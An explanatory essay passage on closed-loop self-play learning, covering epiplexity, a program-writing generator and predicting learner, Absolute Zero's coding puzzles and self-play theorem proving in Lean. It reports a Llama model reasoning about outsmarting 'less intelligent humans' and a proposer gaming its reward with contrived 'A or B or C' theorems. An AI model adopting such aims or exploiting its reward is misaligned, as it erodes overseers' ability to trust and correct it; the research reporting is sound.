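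Mutual information does not account for this work. It measures what an ideal reasoner could conclude if it drew every consequence of its information without any computation. Such a reasoner gains nothing from being told the factors, a proof, or the best move in a chess position, because it already had them. A closed loop could therefore factor every number it met and prove the Riemann hypothesis without violating the inequality, since these discoveries add no information about the world in the theorem's sense.

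Even Zenil and colleagues, who doubt closed loops, accept that when resources are finite, how a system represents and searches information affects which parts of it the system can reach. They treat the conservation of information as an upper limit that doesn't determine which method to use.

A quicker way to factor 8,051 is to notice that it is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both methods give the same answer, but the shortcut is more useful to learn because it works for other products of two nearby numbers. For example, 9,991 is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103. An agent that practised on many such products might discover the shortcut without outside help, and could then use it on numbers it had never seen.

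Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply this kind of asymmetry to self-play. A proposer can multiply 83 by 97 and give the solver the product to factor, which is harder than multiplying. One multiplication is enough to check the answer. A model can therefore set and mark problems that it can't yet solve, even when the proposer and the solver share the same weights. But the gap in difficulty must not be too wide. If the proposer multiplies two 300-digit primes, no known method will let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time. The primes might as well be random digits to the solver, and it learns nothing from the attempt.

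### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does count what a limited learner gains. It builds on an old idea in statistics, that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description. The description has two parts, a program that captures the patterns and a record of whatever the program fails to predict. Their addition is a time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *t*, they look for the program *P* that minimises

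|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data, so log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, and E means the average over the data that might have come up. If *Q* is the program that wins, then

Sₜ(*X*) = |*Q*| and Hₜ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*Q*(*X*)].

Sₜ is the *epiplexity*, the reusable structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. Hₜ is the residual noise, which still looks random to that learner.

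Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 950,000 bits of a dataset unexplained. A 50,000-bit program captures more patterns and leaves 600,000, and a 300,000-bit program leaves 500,000. Adding each program's length to the bits it leaves unexplained gives totals of 951,000, 650,000 and 800,000. If these are the only candidates, the 50,000-bit program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity of the data is 50,000 bits and the residual noise is 600,000.

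A string has high epiplexity only if it contains patterns that take a long program to describe. A string of coin tosses has almost none, because the best available program is very short and assigns heads and tails equal probability. A string that endlessly repeats 01 also has almost none, though unlike the coin tosses it contains no noise.

Researchers can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and watch how the prediction error falls. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the falling error curve and its final level. With pure noise the error never falls, and with a trivial pattern it drops at once, so the area is small in both cases. The area is large when the network keeps learning and the error continues to fall.

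Finzi and colleagues used this approach to test whether computation alone can create structure. They took a row of 64 black or white cells and repeatedly applied a simple rule that updates each cell according to its neighbours. Each rule fits in eight bits. They trained networks to predict the row after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned the simple repeating pattern that rule 15 produced, but could not predict rule 30's output at all. With rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, because the rule generates moving shapes whose behaviour a network can learn. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. A loop can therefore use any amount of computing power to generate data and still produce nothing worth learning.

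A second experiment changed only the order of existing data. The researchers trained small networks on records of chess games, some with the moves first and the final position last, and others the other way round. The two versions contained the same information in the classical sense. Predicting the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the final position from the moves, and the networks that had to do it extracted more structure. After some further training, they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

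A learner can acquire a skill that its data source never used. In another test, a program produced sequences of eight symbols by following a table of probabilities, and the networks received the table with parts missing. To predict the symbols well, they had to estimate the missing numbers from the sequence so far. They learned to do this, although the program itself only looked the numbers up. This qualifies the argument that a model trained to copy another can at best equal it. The student can't gain information about the world, but it may need abilities that the source lacks to match the source's output.

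### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero's training algorithm is also short. Yet training produced a network whose tens of millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, encode knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces. According to classical information theory, these weights contain almost no new information, because the rules and the algorithm already determine them, apart from some random choices.

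Epiplexity gives a more sensible answer because it accounts for limited computing time. With unlimited time, a tiny program could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. For that player, good chess contains very little structure beyond the rules. No real machine could finish the calculation, so a real player needs shortcuts, and good ones take a long program to write down. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the information in AlphaZero's weights came from the computation itself. The number of weights overstates the amount of information, since a network can store the same knowledge redundantly.

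Their experiments with rule 54 showed the same contrast on a small scale. Below a certain amount of computing power, the best networks relied on an ever larger stock of learned patterns. Above that threshold, networks that worked through the intermediate steps one by one suddenly became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped because these networks could use brute force instead of learned shortcuts.

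The account of AlphaZero is an interpretation, though, and the theorems behind it are weaker than one might hope. The theorem that computation can create information concerns pseudorandom generators, which turn a short seed into a long string that looks random. Their output has more noise than the seed, but hardly any more structure. A separate theorem shows that high epiplexity exists, but the amount it guarantees grows only with the logarithm of the data's length, which Finzi and colleagues call very modest. Both theorems also rely on an unproven assumption from cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The belief that simple rules can yield a lot of learnable structure rests on the experiments and on examples such as chess.

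### What thinking can and cannot supply

The reply works for every subject in which the starting information already determines the answer. Mathematics is the clearest case, but the same is true of planning with an accurate model of the situation, as in Go, and of working out unused implications of known facts. If one article reports that a mineral blocks an enzyme, and another that a disease depends on that enzyme, a model given both articles could suggest the mineral as a treatment even if nobody has connected the two findings. The suggestion would be new and useful, but only a trial could show whether the treatment works.

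Liu and colleagues hold that a loop with no outside data is still "fundamentally bounded by finite information". By the inequality, this is right for facts about the world, but it is less clear for logical consequences, because a handful of axioms has infinitely many theorems. A loop in mathematics will always have more to discover. If it stalls, the reason will probably be that its proposer keeps returning to familiar patterns, or that the next discovery needs more computing power than the loop has.

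A closed system cannot learn facts that depend on observations it doesn't have. The circle of philosophers could in time have discovered all of modern number theory, but not how many moons Jupiter has, because nobody in ancient Athens had seen any of them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls such facts *contingent information*, in contrast to general patterns, such as copying and recursion, that help with prediction in many domains.

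Even a computer large enough to simulate the universe couldn't work out the moons from the laws of physics alone, because the laws don't specify every detail of how the universe began, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, and asked it for the state of the system far in the future. Knowing the starting point made almost no difference to its predictions, but the model did learn the butterfly-shaped region in which the system spends its time. Calculation can thus give the typical behaviour of a chaotic system such as the weather, but forecasting the weather on a particular day also requires recent measurements.

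The reply also doesn't explain where the aim of the feedback comes from. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is useful to anyone, so a system could become very skilled at a pointless game. The observer's wishes are also facts about the world, so the inequality implies that a closed system can never hold more information about them than its designers built in. It can work out what their instructions imply, but where the instructions are incomplete or mistaken, more thinking will not reveal what the designers meant. This is not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because a single formal statement captures the whole wish. Nobody has written such a statement for good judgement or sound science, so a closed system that pursued them would depend on a critic its designers could no longer correct.

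## Two models that start from nothing and train on their own programs

Cowsik and colleagues built a loop from two neural networks that begin with random weights. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict what the programs print. Neither trains on any human text, image or recording. The loop starts with much less than AlphaZero, which had the rules of a game, or a language model that begins self-play after training on much of what people have written. The researchers then measured how well the second network predicted web pages, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and source code.

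### Writing programs and predicting their output

In this loop, the proposer is a network called the generator, which writes the programs, and the solver is a second network called the learner. The programs are in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. The variant has eight instructions, which act on a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. Two instructions move left or right along the row, two add or subtract one, one prints the current cell, one reads a random number into it, and two mark the start and end of a loop that repeats until the current cell holds zero. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

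Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops each program after a fixed number of steps. Even a generator with random weights therefore produces programs that can run from the first round.

The language is small but universal, meaning its programs can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so the generator can in principle produce any pattern that a computer can. This approach comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. The ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can do this exactly, but *Learning Universal Predictors* approximated it by training networks on the output of randomly drawn programs. Cowsik and colleagues replaced the random draw with a generator that learns which programs to write.

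In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the machine runs them along with some older programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner trains on the outputs by predicting the next byte (a number from 0 to 255), as a language model does with tokens of text. Each program then receives a score, and the generator trains on these scores by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from random sampling, which favours short programs.

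The learner's training data can't contain a wrong answer, because the right answer is whatever the program printed. Scoring the generator is the difficult part.

### Scoring a program

If a generator were rewarded for how badly the learner predicts a program's output, it could write `+[>,.<]` in every round and teach the learner nothing. This program reads random numbers and prints them forever, so the best any learner can do is assign equal probability to all 256 byte values, which gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

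Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that build on what the learner has recently managed to learn. The score is

*r* = | Σ *gᵢ* · *Pᵢ* · (*θᵢ*,past − *θᵢ*,now) |,

where the sum runs over all the learner's weights. The gradient *gᵢ* is the rate at which the learner's error on this program's output rises as weight *i* increases. The last factor is the difference between the weight's value halfway through training so far and its value now. In round 1,000, for example, it compares the current weights with those from round 500. *Pᵢ* is the step size that the training procedure currently uses for that weight.

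Suppose the learner has only two weights, with both step sizes equal to 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 2 and the second hasn't changed, so the differences are −2 and 0. If a new program has gradients of −0.5 and 0.1, raising the first weight further would reduce the error on it. Its score is |(−0.5) × (−2) + 0.1 × 0| = 1. A program that the learner has already mastered has gradients near zero, so its score is almost zero. Random output produces large gradients, but they point in a different direction each time. If the large gradient is on the second weight, as with gradients of 0 and 0.9, the score is zero.

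This is a working example of the rough proxy Schaul had in mind when he suggested that a system inventing its own games might judge them by the speed of learning. In tests with a learner of one million weights, the choice of reward made a large difference. The chosen reward led to a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Measuring the speed of learning directly, as the drop in the learner's error after a training step, gave 7.40, though some of those runs went badly wrong. Random programs with no generator gave 7.75. Reversing the sign of the reward gave 10.62, which is worse than guessing.

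Another test complicates the explanation. The researchers shuffled the rewards within each batch, so that programs received one another's scores. The loss on text rose only to 5.96, which means about three quarters of the advantage over random programs remained even though the scores no longer reflected which programs were useful. The generator was still training on its own earlier programs and on altered copies of them, which may helpfully narrow its output whatever the scores are. The reward mattered more for images, where shuffling it removed over 60% of the advantage.

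### How much improvement the computing power bought

The main experiments used learners of several sizes, all with fewer than 25 million weights, and up to 34.36 billion bytes of training data. The researchers then tested the learners on real data without training them on any of it. On every kind of data, the loss *L* fell with computing power *C* roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*).

*E* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and the rest of the loss is the reducible loss. Using *k* times as much computing power multiplies the reducible loss by *k*^(−*α*). This factor equals ½ when *k* = 2^(1/*α*), so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much computing power.

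For web text the exponent *α* is 0.123, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^8.13, or about 280 times as much computing power. Halving it again takes another factor of 280, for a total of about 78,000 times the original amount. Ten times the computing power removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss. A loop on such a curve therefore slows down unless its computing power keeps multiplying.

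The table gives the exponents Cowsik and colleagues fitted, the extra computing power each implies, and the exponents they found in other research that trained models directly on such data.

| Test data | Exponent *α* | Computing power needed to halve the reducible loss | Exponents from training on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 280 times | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 119 times | 0.065–0.10 |
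| Images, colours interleaved | 0.066 | 36,000 times | none given |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 14 times | 0.12–0.14 |
| Speech, 16-bit | 0.141 | 136 times | none given |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 16 times | none given |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 216 times | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 394 times | 0.17 |
| Python code | 0.113 | 461 times | none given |
| DNA | 0.435 | 4.9 times | 0.01–0.06 |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The two image rows are for the same pictures with their bytes in a different order. The researchers saw no appreciable difference in how well the learner predicted them, yet one exponent implies 119 times as much computing power and the other implies 36,000 times as much. The fit estimates the floor and the exponent together, and a higher estimated floor makes the remaining loss seem to fall faster.

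A good exponent also doesn't guarantee good predictions. A predictor based only on how often each character appears in English would score between 4 and 5 bits per byte on ordinary text, better than the million-weight learner's 5.34, though larger learners did better. The DNA data contain only eight symbols, the four bases in capital and small letters. Learning to predict only those eight cuts the loss from 8 bits per byte to 3, so some of the steep improvement on DNA may have little to do with biology.

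The curves can't show a decline, either. Each one joins the best results at every level of computing power, chosen from different model sizes, training lengths and numbers of models averaged together, so a run that stalled or got worse would drop out of the curve. A separate test gives better evidence that the loop kept improving. The researchers trained new learners on programs from successive stages of the generator's training. Programs from later stages contained more learnable structure, measured as epiplexity, and the learners trained on them predicted real text, audio and images better.

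### What the generator found

The researchers searched the generator's programs for well-known kinds of sequence, using the machine's arithmetic, in which 0 follows 255. By round 512 the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, as well as geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, the researchers found 1,526 arithmetic sequences, such as the odd numbers, and none of the other four kinds.

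One of the generator's discoveries, `+[.L>]`, shows why random search is so slow. It prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Each position can hold any of 19 symbols, including the one that ends a program, so the chance of drawing these six symbols followed by the end symbol is one in 19⁷, about one in 894 million. The generator wrote a program of this kind by round 256, after producing roughly 260,000 new programs.

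The instruction `L` adds three times a cell's value to its neighbour. It is one of ten abbreviations that people added to the language because such patterns are common in human-written programs. The random search used the same abbreviations, so they can't explain why the generator was faster, but they made some sequences much easier to find than others. Nobody has yet tested whether the learner predicts real data better because of these sequences.

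Cowsik and colleagues also tested whether the learner could work out a new task from examples. In the addition task, it might be given 0, 12, 30, 42, then 0, 7, 9, 16, and finally 0, 100, 50. Each 0 marks the start of an example, and the correct continuation is 150. The learner's weights stayed fixed, so it had to infer the rule from the sequence.

With no examples, the model guessed common bytes. After a few, it copied earlier numbers, and then its predictions became less confident. After about four examples, it began to add the lower half of each number's eight binary digits correctly, and by eight examples it could add the upper half too. It reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, looking up pairs in a list, and tracking a stack, in which the last item added is the first to come off. It also learned to pick the largest or smallest of several numbers.

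### Random programs, grammars and random networks

Learners trained on a fixed supply of random programs improved far more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. Both methods drew on the same programming language, so a universal language isn't enough by itself, and progress depends on which programs the learner sees.

A second competing method trained learners on strings from random grammars, which were generated by a procedure that people had designed. Each grammar was a small set of rules for building strings out of nested parts, much as a sentence contains phrases. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, but clearly worse on images, music and speech. They could also look up pairs in a list, but did poorly at the other tasks. So on language, where an intelligence explosion would presumably need to do well, a simple idea supplied by people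 still worked better than self-play.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) may provide a stronger fixed rival. Bloem made the training data by passing noise through small neural networks with random weights. These networks are recurrent, meaning that they carry a memory of what they have read from one symbol to the next. Most of their output went back into the data pool, where another random network could process it again, so structure accumulated over many passes. The generating networks did not learn, and nobody scored the sequences.

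Bloem trained a larger network on about 20 million such sequences, each 512 characters long. Without having seen any real text, it predicted Wikipedia articles and source code better than a standard method that counts which characters tend to follow the last few. Larger versions predicted better. When he then trained it on real data, it reached roughly the same final performance as a network that started from random weights, but about a million sequences sooner.

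Bloem also compared his random networks with random programs as sources of data, and the networks worked better. He suspects this is partly because ordinary AI chips run networks efficiently. Cowsik and colleagues showed that their generator beats random programs but did not compare it with Bloem's networks, so it is unclear how much of their result needs self-play. One hint that self-play helps is that their learner reversed strings almost perfectly, while Bloem's model failed a simple test in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. However, the two tests differ in their details.

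Yoav Levine, who supervised the self-play experiment, says in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* that the experiment disproved the assumption that a model must first take in enormous amounts of real-world data to learn anything useful. Bloem's results had counted against that assumption a year earlier. Levine also calls the work "still a proof of concept involving small models".

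### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues offer an explanation for how a network that has never seen a word can predict text. They say that ordinary training data mix contingent information, which is particular to one world or dataset, with *universal structure*, their name for the general patterns that many different processes share.

Suppose an article begins by naming Paris as the capital of France and later says "the capital, P". A model that has learned to copy can continue with "aris" because "Paris" appears earlier. If the article hasn't named the city, no amount of practice with programs will teach the model its name.

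The researchers add this distinction to a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and its data:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*c^*β* + *c*/*D*u^*γ*.

*N* is the number of weights, *D*c the amount of contingent information and *D*u the amount of universal structure. The exponents here are separate from the one in the table. Self-play increases *D*u but does not change *D*c, so the third term becomes part of the floor. If the loop produces universal structure at a rate that follows a power law, the loss will follow one too, but it will level off higher than it would with real data. The third term would be infinite for a learner with no contingent information, so the formula is best read as a sketch. In practice, the learner gets a little contingent information from the passage it is continuing.

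When a model trains on real data, both kinds of information grow together, and the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates. Suppose the contingent term falls as the amount of data to the power −0.3 and the universal term as the power −0.1. After a millionfold increase in data, the contingent term is under 2% of its original size and the universal term is still 25%, so the universal term determines the shape of the curve. Cowsik and colleagues found exponents broadly similar to those from training on real data. They cautiously suggest that learning universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more data. This is possible, but exponents this sensitive are weak evidence for it. The match could also be a coincidence, because a generator and the internet may not supply universal structure at similar rates.

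Research on warming up language models gives a better idea of what transfers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly on artificial sequences, such as interleaved pairs of brackets, and then on ordinary data. Their models had between 500 million and 7 billion weights, far more than the self-play learners. At 3 billion weights, the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training, while an equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference. They found gains only from exercises that improved the model's ability to retrieve something from far back in a text. They found no consistent sign that brackets taught a model something like grammar, as earlier researchers had thought. The kind of data matters too, since in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) practice at sorting helped models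 with natural language but not with code.

These warm-ups used fixed data, but Cowsik and colleagues ran a similar test with their self-play learner. A network that started from its self-play weights finished learning from a set of sound recordings after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The gap in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, so the main benefit was speed. The comparison leaves out the computing power used for self-play. The researchers justify this by noting that one set of weights can be reused for many later tasks.

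A learner that predicts well on average can still do poorly on a particular source, even when computation can supply the source's patterns. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies networks that approximate the ideal predictor with a small average error *η*. The extra error on one source can be as large as roughly *η* × 2^*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source, so each additional bit doubles this limit. With *η* at 0.001 and *K* at 20, the limit is already about 1,000. Most sources won't reach it, but Suwandi proves that infinitely many come within a constant factor of it. The programs behind web pages or speech are surely much longer than 20 bits, so only tests can show how well a learner will predict them.

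Cowsik and colleagues see self-play as a way to prepare a model to learn facts about a particular world faster, or to keep it improving once useful data run short. They don't claim that self-play can replace real data, and they write that such facts "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

### How closed was the loop?

Nothing from outside entered any single run, but the researchers used real data to choose the settings. They picked the learning rates, batch size and strength of the penalty on the generator that gave the lowest average loss on web text and DNA. They acknowledge this as a limited leak, which affects the results on images, speech and music less than those on text and DNA.

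The leak carried very little information. If the researchers had picked each of four settings from eight possible values, their choices would have conveyed at most 12 bits, far too few to teach the learner English spelling. But a few bits can decide whether a loop works. The researchers used real data to choose the settings because the loop offered no obvious way to do so. Its training loss is a poor guide, since the generator keeps changing the problems and can lower the loss by making them easier.

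People also chose the reward, after trying several on small models, and this choice mattered even more. In the published comparison, the rewards were evaluated on real data, and the loss on web text ranged from 5.06 to 10.62. A version without the absolute value had the lowest loss on web text but did worse than the chosen reward on eight of the ten test sets, including images, speech and DNA, so someone had to decide which kinds of data mattered most.

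## Language models that set themselves problems a machine can check

The networks in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment had to discover even the Fibonacci numbers for themselves. A language model that has already trained on human text and code can start much further along. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) put such a model in a loop where it writes small programming puzzles, tries to solve them and trains on the results. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The "zero" in the title means that no human-made training data is added during self-play, although the model has already learned from a great deal of human work.

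### One round of Absolute Zero

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver is given part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest. To find the output, it traces what the program does to the input. To find an input, it searches for one that makes the program return the given output. To find the program, it writes code from several input-output pairs and a short description, and the code must also work on pairs it wasn't given.

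The same model proposes and solves the puzzles. To propose one, it reads a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. The interpreter runs each new program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different results. A filter also rejects programs that use packages that could damage the system. The interpreter fills in the output, so the model can pose a problem without knowing the answer. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest of the initial puzzles.

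If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues say they want puzzles of moderate difficulty, but the reward formula gives the proposer the most for puzzles that the solver almost always fails. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for a puzzle solved once and 0.125 for a puzzle solved seven times.

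In one puzzle the model wrote, the program takes a list of numbers and a target. It calculates the running total after each number, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The interpreter ran the program on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver then had to find an input that gives 1. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After three more failures, it tried the list 2, −1, 1 with the same target. Its running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last is 1 more than the middle one, so the program returns the middle one, 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that produces the right output counts.

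If two of eight attempts at this puzzle succeed, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer scores 0.75. Each correct answer scores 1, and each wrong one scores −0.5. Training compares every score with the average for the same role and type of puzzle, so the model becomes more likely to test inputs step by step and to write more puzzles like this one.

### What the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which they used in training. The table gives the average of the two subjects' scores, as a percentage. The models come from the Qwen and Llama families, and the "Coder" versions had extra training on code before the loop began.

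| Starting model | Weights | Before self-play | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-weight Coder model, trained without human-made problems, finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model that had practised on them. This is impressive, but the lead depends on the comparison. In programming, it led its nearest rival by only 0.3 points. In mathematics, it scored 39.1, while the best model trained on human-made problems scored 45.8. The overall runner-up had also started from the plain Qwen2.5 model, not the Coder version, and reached 48.6 by practising on 57,000 human-made problems. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the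 plain model, so human-made problems worked better from that starting point.

Learning to propose puzzles mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the plain Qwen model only for solving puzzles, and not for writing good ones, it still reached 45.4, achieving four fifths of the full gain. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they instead removed the find-the-program puzzles or hid the earlier puzzles from the proposer.

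The Llama model sometimes wrote alarming things while reasoning. In one case it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nobody knows whether this reflected anything more than the phrasing of its training text. Either way, the interpreter checks only answers, so the reward did not discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of loop still needs human oversight.

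### What happened when others repeated the loop

By the end of training, the 7- and 14-billion-weight Coder models were still improving at puzzles like the ones they set themselves, while the 3-billion-weight model had levelled off. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of self-play and measured the puzzles' epiplexity, the amount of structure a model could learn from them. If self-play is working well, this amount should rise each round, because a better solver needs puzzles with more structure to learn.

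Instead, it fluctuated widely. The solver got worse, and the proposer's puzzles collapsed into a few patterns.

In a separate experiment, they compared proposers and solvers of different sizes. Find-the-program puzzles contained far more learnable structure than the other two types, which fits the drop Zhao and colleagues saw when they removed these puzzles. A newer proposer with 4 billion weights produced richer puzzles than an older one with 14 billion. The amount of structure solvers extracted rose with their size up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the largest could memorise the puzzles instead.

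Liu and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and diagnostic, and they note that other researchers have not yet widely tested epiplexity as a measure. They also warn that a loop can produce more learnable structure without making the solver better at anything people want. Their result therefore doesn't show that every version of Absolute Zero must decline, only that a perfect check on answers is not enough to prevent decline.

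The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver fails, regardless of whether the failures lead to a new idea or come from tedium. Imagine a program that multiplies a number by 7, subtracts 3, keeps the last two digits, and repeats this forty times. A solver that works out the result without running the program will often make mistakes, so it may succeed only once in eight attempts, and the proposer earns 0.875. Each of a thousand variants of the program would earn about as much for as long as the solver kept making mistakes, even though they all exercise the same skill.

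### Proving theorems by self-play

Formal mathematics is a better place to look for long-lasting gains, because Lean, the proof checker in Schaul's example, can check any proposed proof, and there are infinitely many theorems to prove.

Without new problems, progress takes a lot of computation. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed collection of theorems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and tries again. This took more than 20,000 processor-days. The resulting system proved or disproved 17.0% of one large collection, up from 9.5% when the collection first appeared.

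Dong and Ma (2025) explain in *STP* why this approach stalls. Once a model has proved the easier theorems, almost all its attempts at the others fail, so it has hardly any correct proofs left to learn from. Mathematicians who get stuck like this often make up a related problem and work on that. In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, one language model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes variants of theorems that the solver has already proved. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes these variants as meant to be just beyond the solver's current ability. The solver attempts both the variants and the original theorems, and trains on the proofs that pass the check.

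The new theorems make the supply of correct proofs last longer, but the loop has weaknesses. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), its proposals cluster around particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and its constantly shifting training data make learning unstable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared Dong and Ma's published code with their own new system. The older system was ahead at first, but the new one overtook it after about a million attempted proofs.

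Their system aims at a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, mostly translations into Lean of problems from grade school to undergraduate level. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new. Another copy of the model, called the Guide, then scores the proposer's theorem for relevance and clarity:

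Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, while redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero regardless of its other marks, and no score can go below zero. The proposer's reward is the Guide score times 1 − *s*, where *s* is again the solver's success rate. The proposer gets no reward for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% in each batch.

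Suppose the target is a statement about the sides of any triangle, and the proposer writes a version that assumes the sides are in order of length. If the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and finds it simple and free of unnecessary assumptions, the score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. Training on such proofs may teach the solver the techniques it needs for the general case.

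Bailey and colleagues started from a 7-billion-weight model that its developer, DeepSeek, had already trained extensively on Lean proofs. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, it had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model proved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had practised on those theorems throughout the run.

To estimate how far the gains would go, they fitted the share of theorems proved, *R*, to the number of attempts, *C*:

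*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the share proved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the number of attempts needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how quickly the model approaches the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. A curve of this shape always levels off, so fitting one gives an estimate of the ceiling but doesn't test whether a ceiling exists. Still, the data were consistent with a loop that slows down and leaves about a third of the theorems unproved.

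### Why a proof checker can't choose the theorems

Bailey and colleagues also ran the loop without the Guide, leaving a reward much like Absolute Zero's. At about four million attempts, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but these extra theorems didn't help with the targets. More than 80% of the extra theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

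Such theorems are an easy way for the proposer to earn the reward. Proving "A or B or C or D" only requires proving one of the four, so the proposer can combine one manageable claim with three hopeless ones. The solver will sometimes find the manageable claim and sometimes waste its attempts on the others. Lean accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is contrived and leads to no further results.

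Removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points, to 65.5%, and repeated fits to random halves of the data from the main run varied by about 1.1 points. Still, the system with the Guide stayed ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the target and the Guide, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

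In another experiment, the proposer never changed. Its theorems helped at first, but the solver soon mastered everything it tended to write, and the supply of useful problems shrank. Training the proposer creates a different problem, because it learns to exploit its reward.

The solver can also break the loop. With one popular method of reinforcement learning, the solver's attempts at each theorem became almost identical, so it either proved a theorem every time or never did. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The system's performance then levelled off at about the same point as it would have without self-play.

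The Guide's judgement about which theorems are worth proving came largely from people. Bailey and colleagues made a long trial run, read the proposed theorems, noted their flaws and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. People also supplied the targets. The loop was closed in the sense used here, because nothing entered after the main run began, but it relied on goals and standards that people had set beforehand. The Guide also stayed frozen during the run. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets would need a Guide that learns which intermediate theorems help, since these will change as the solver improves.

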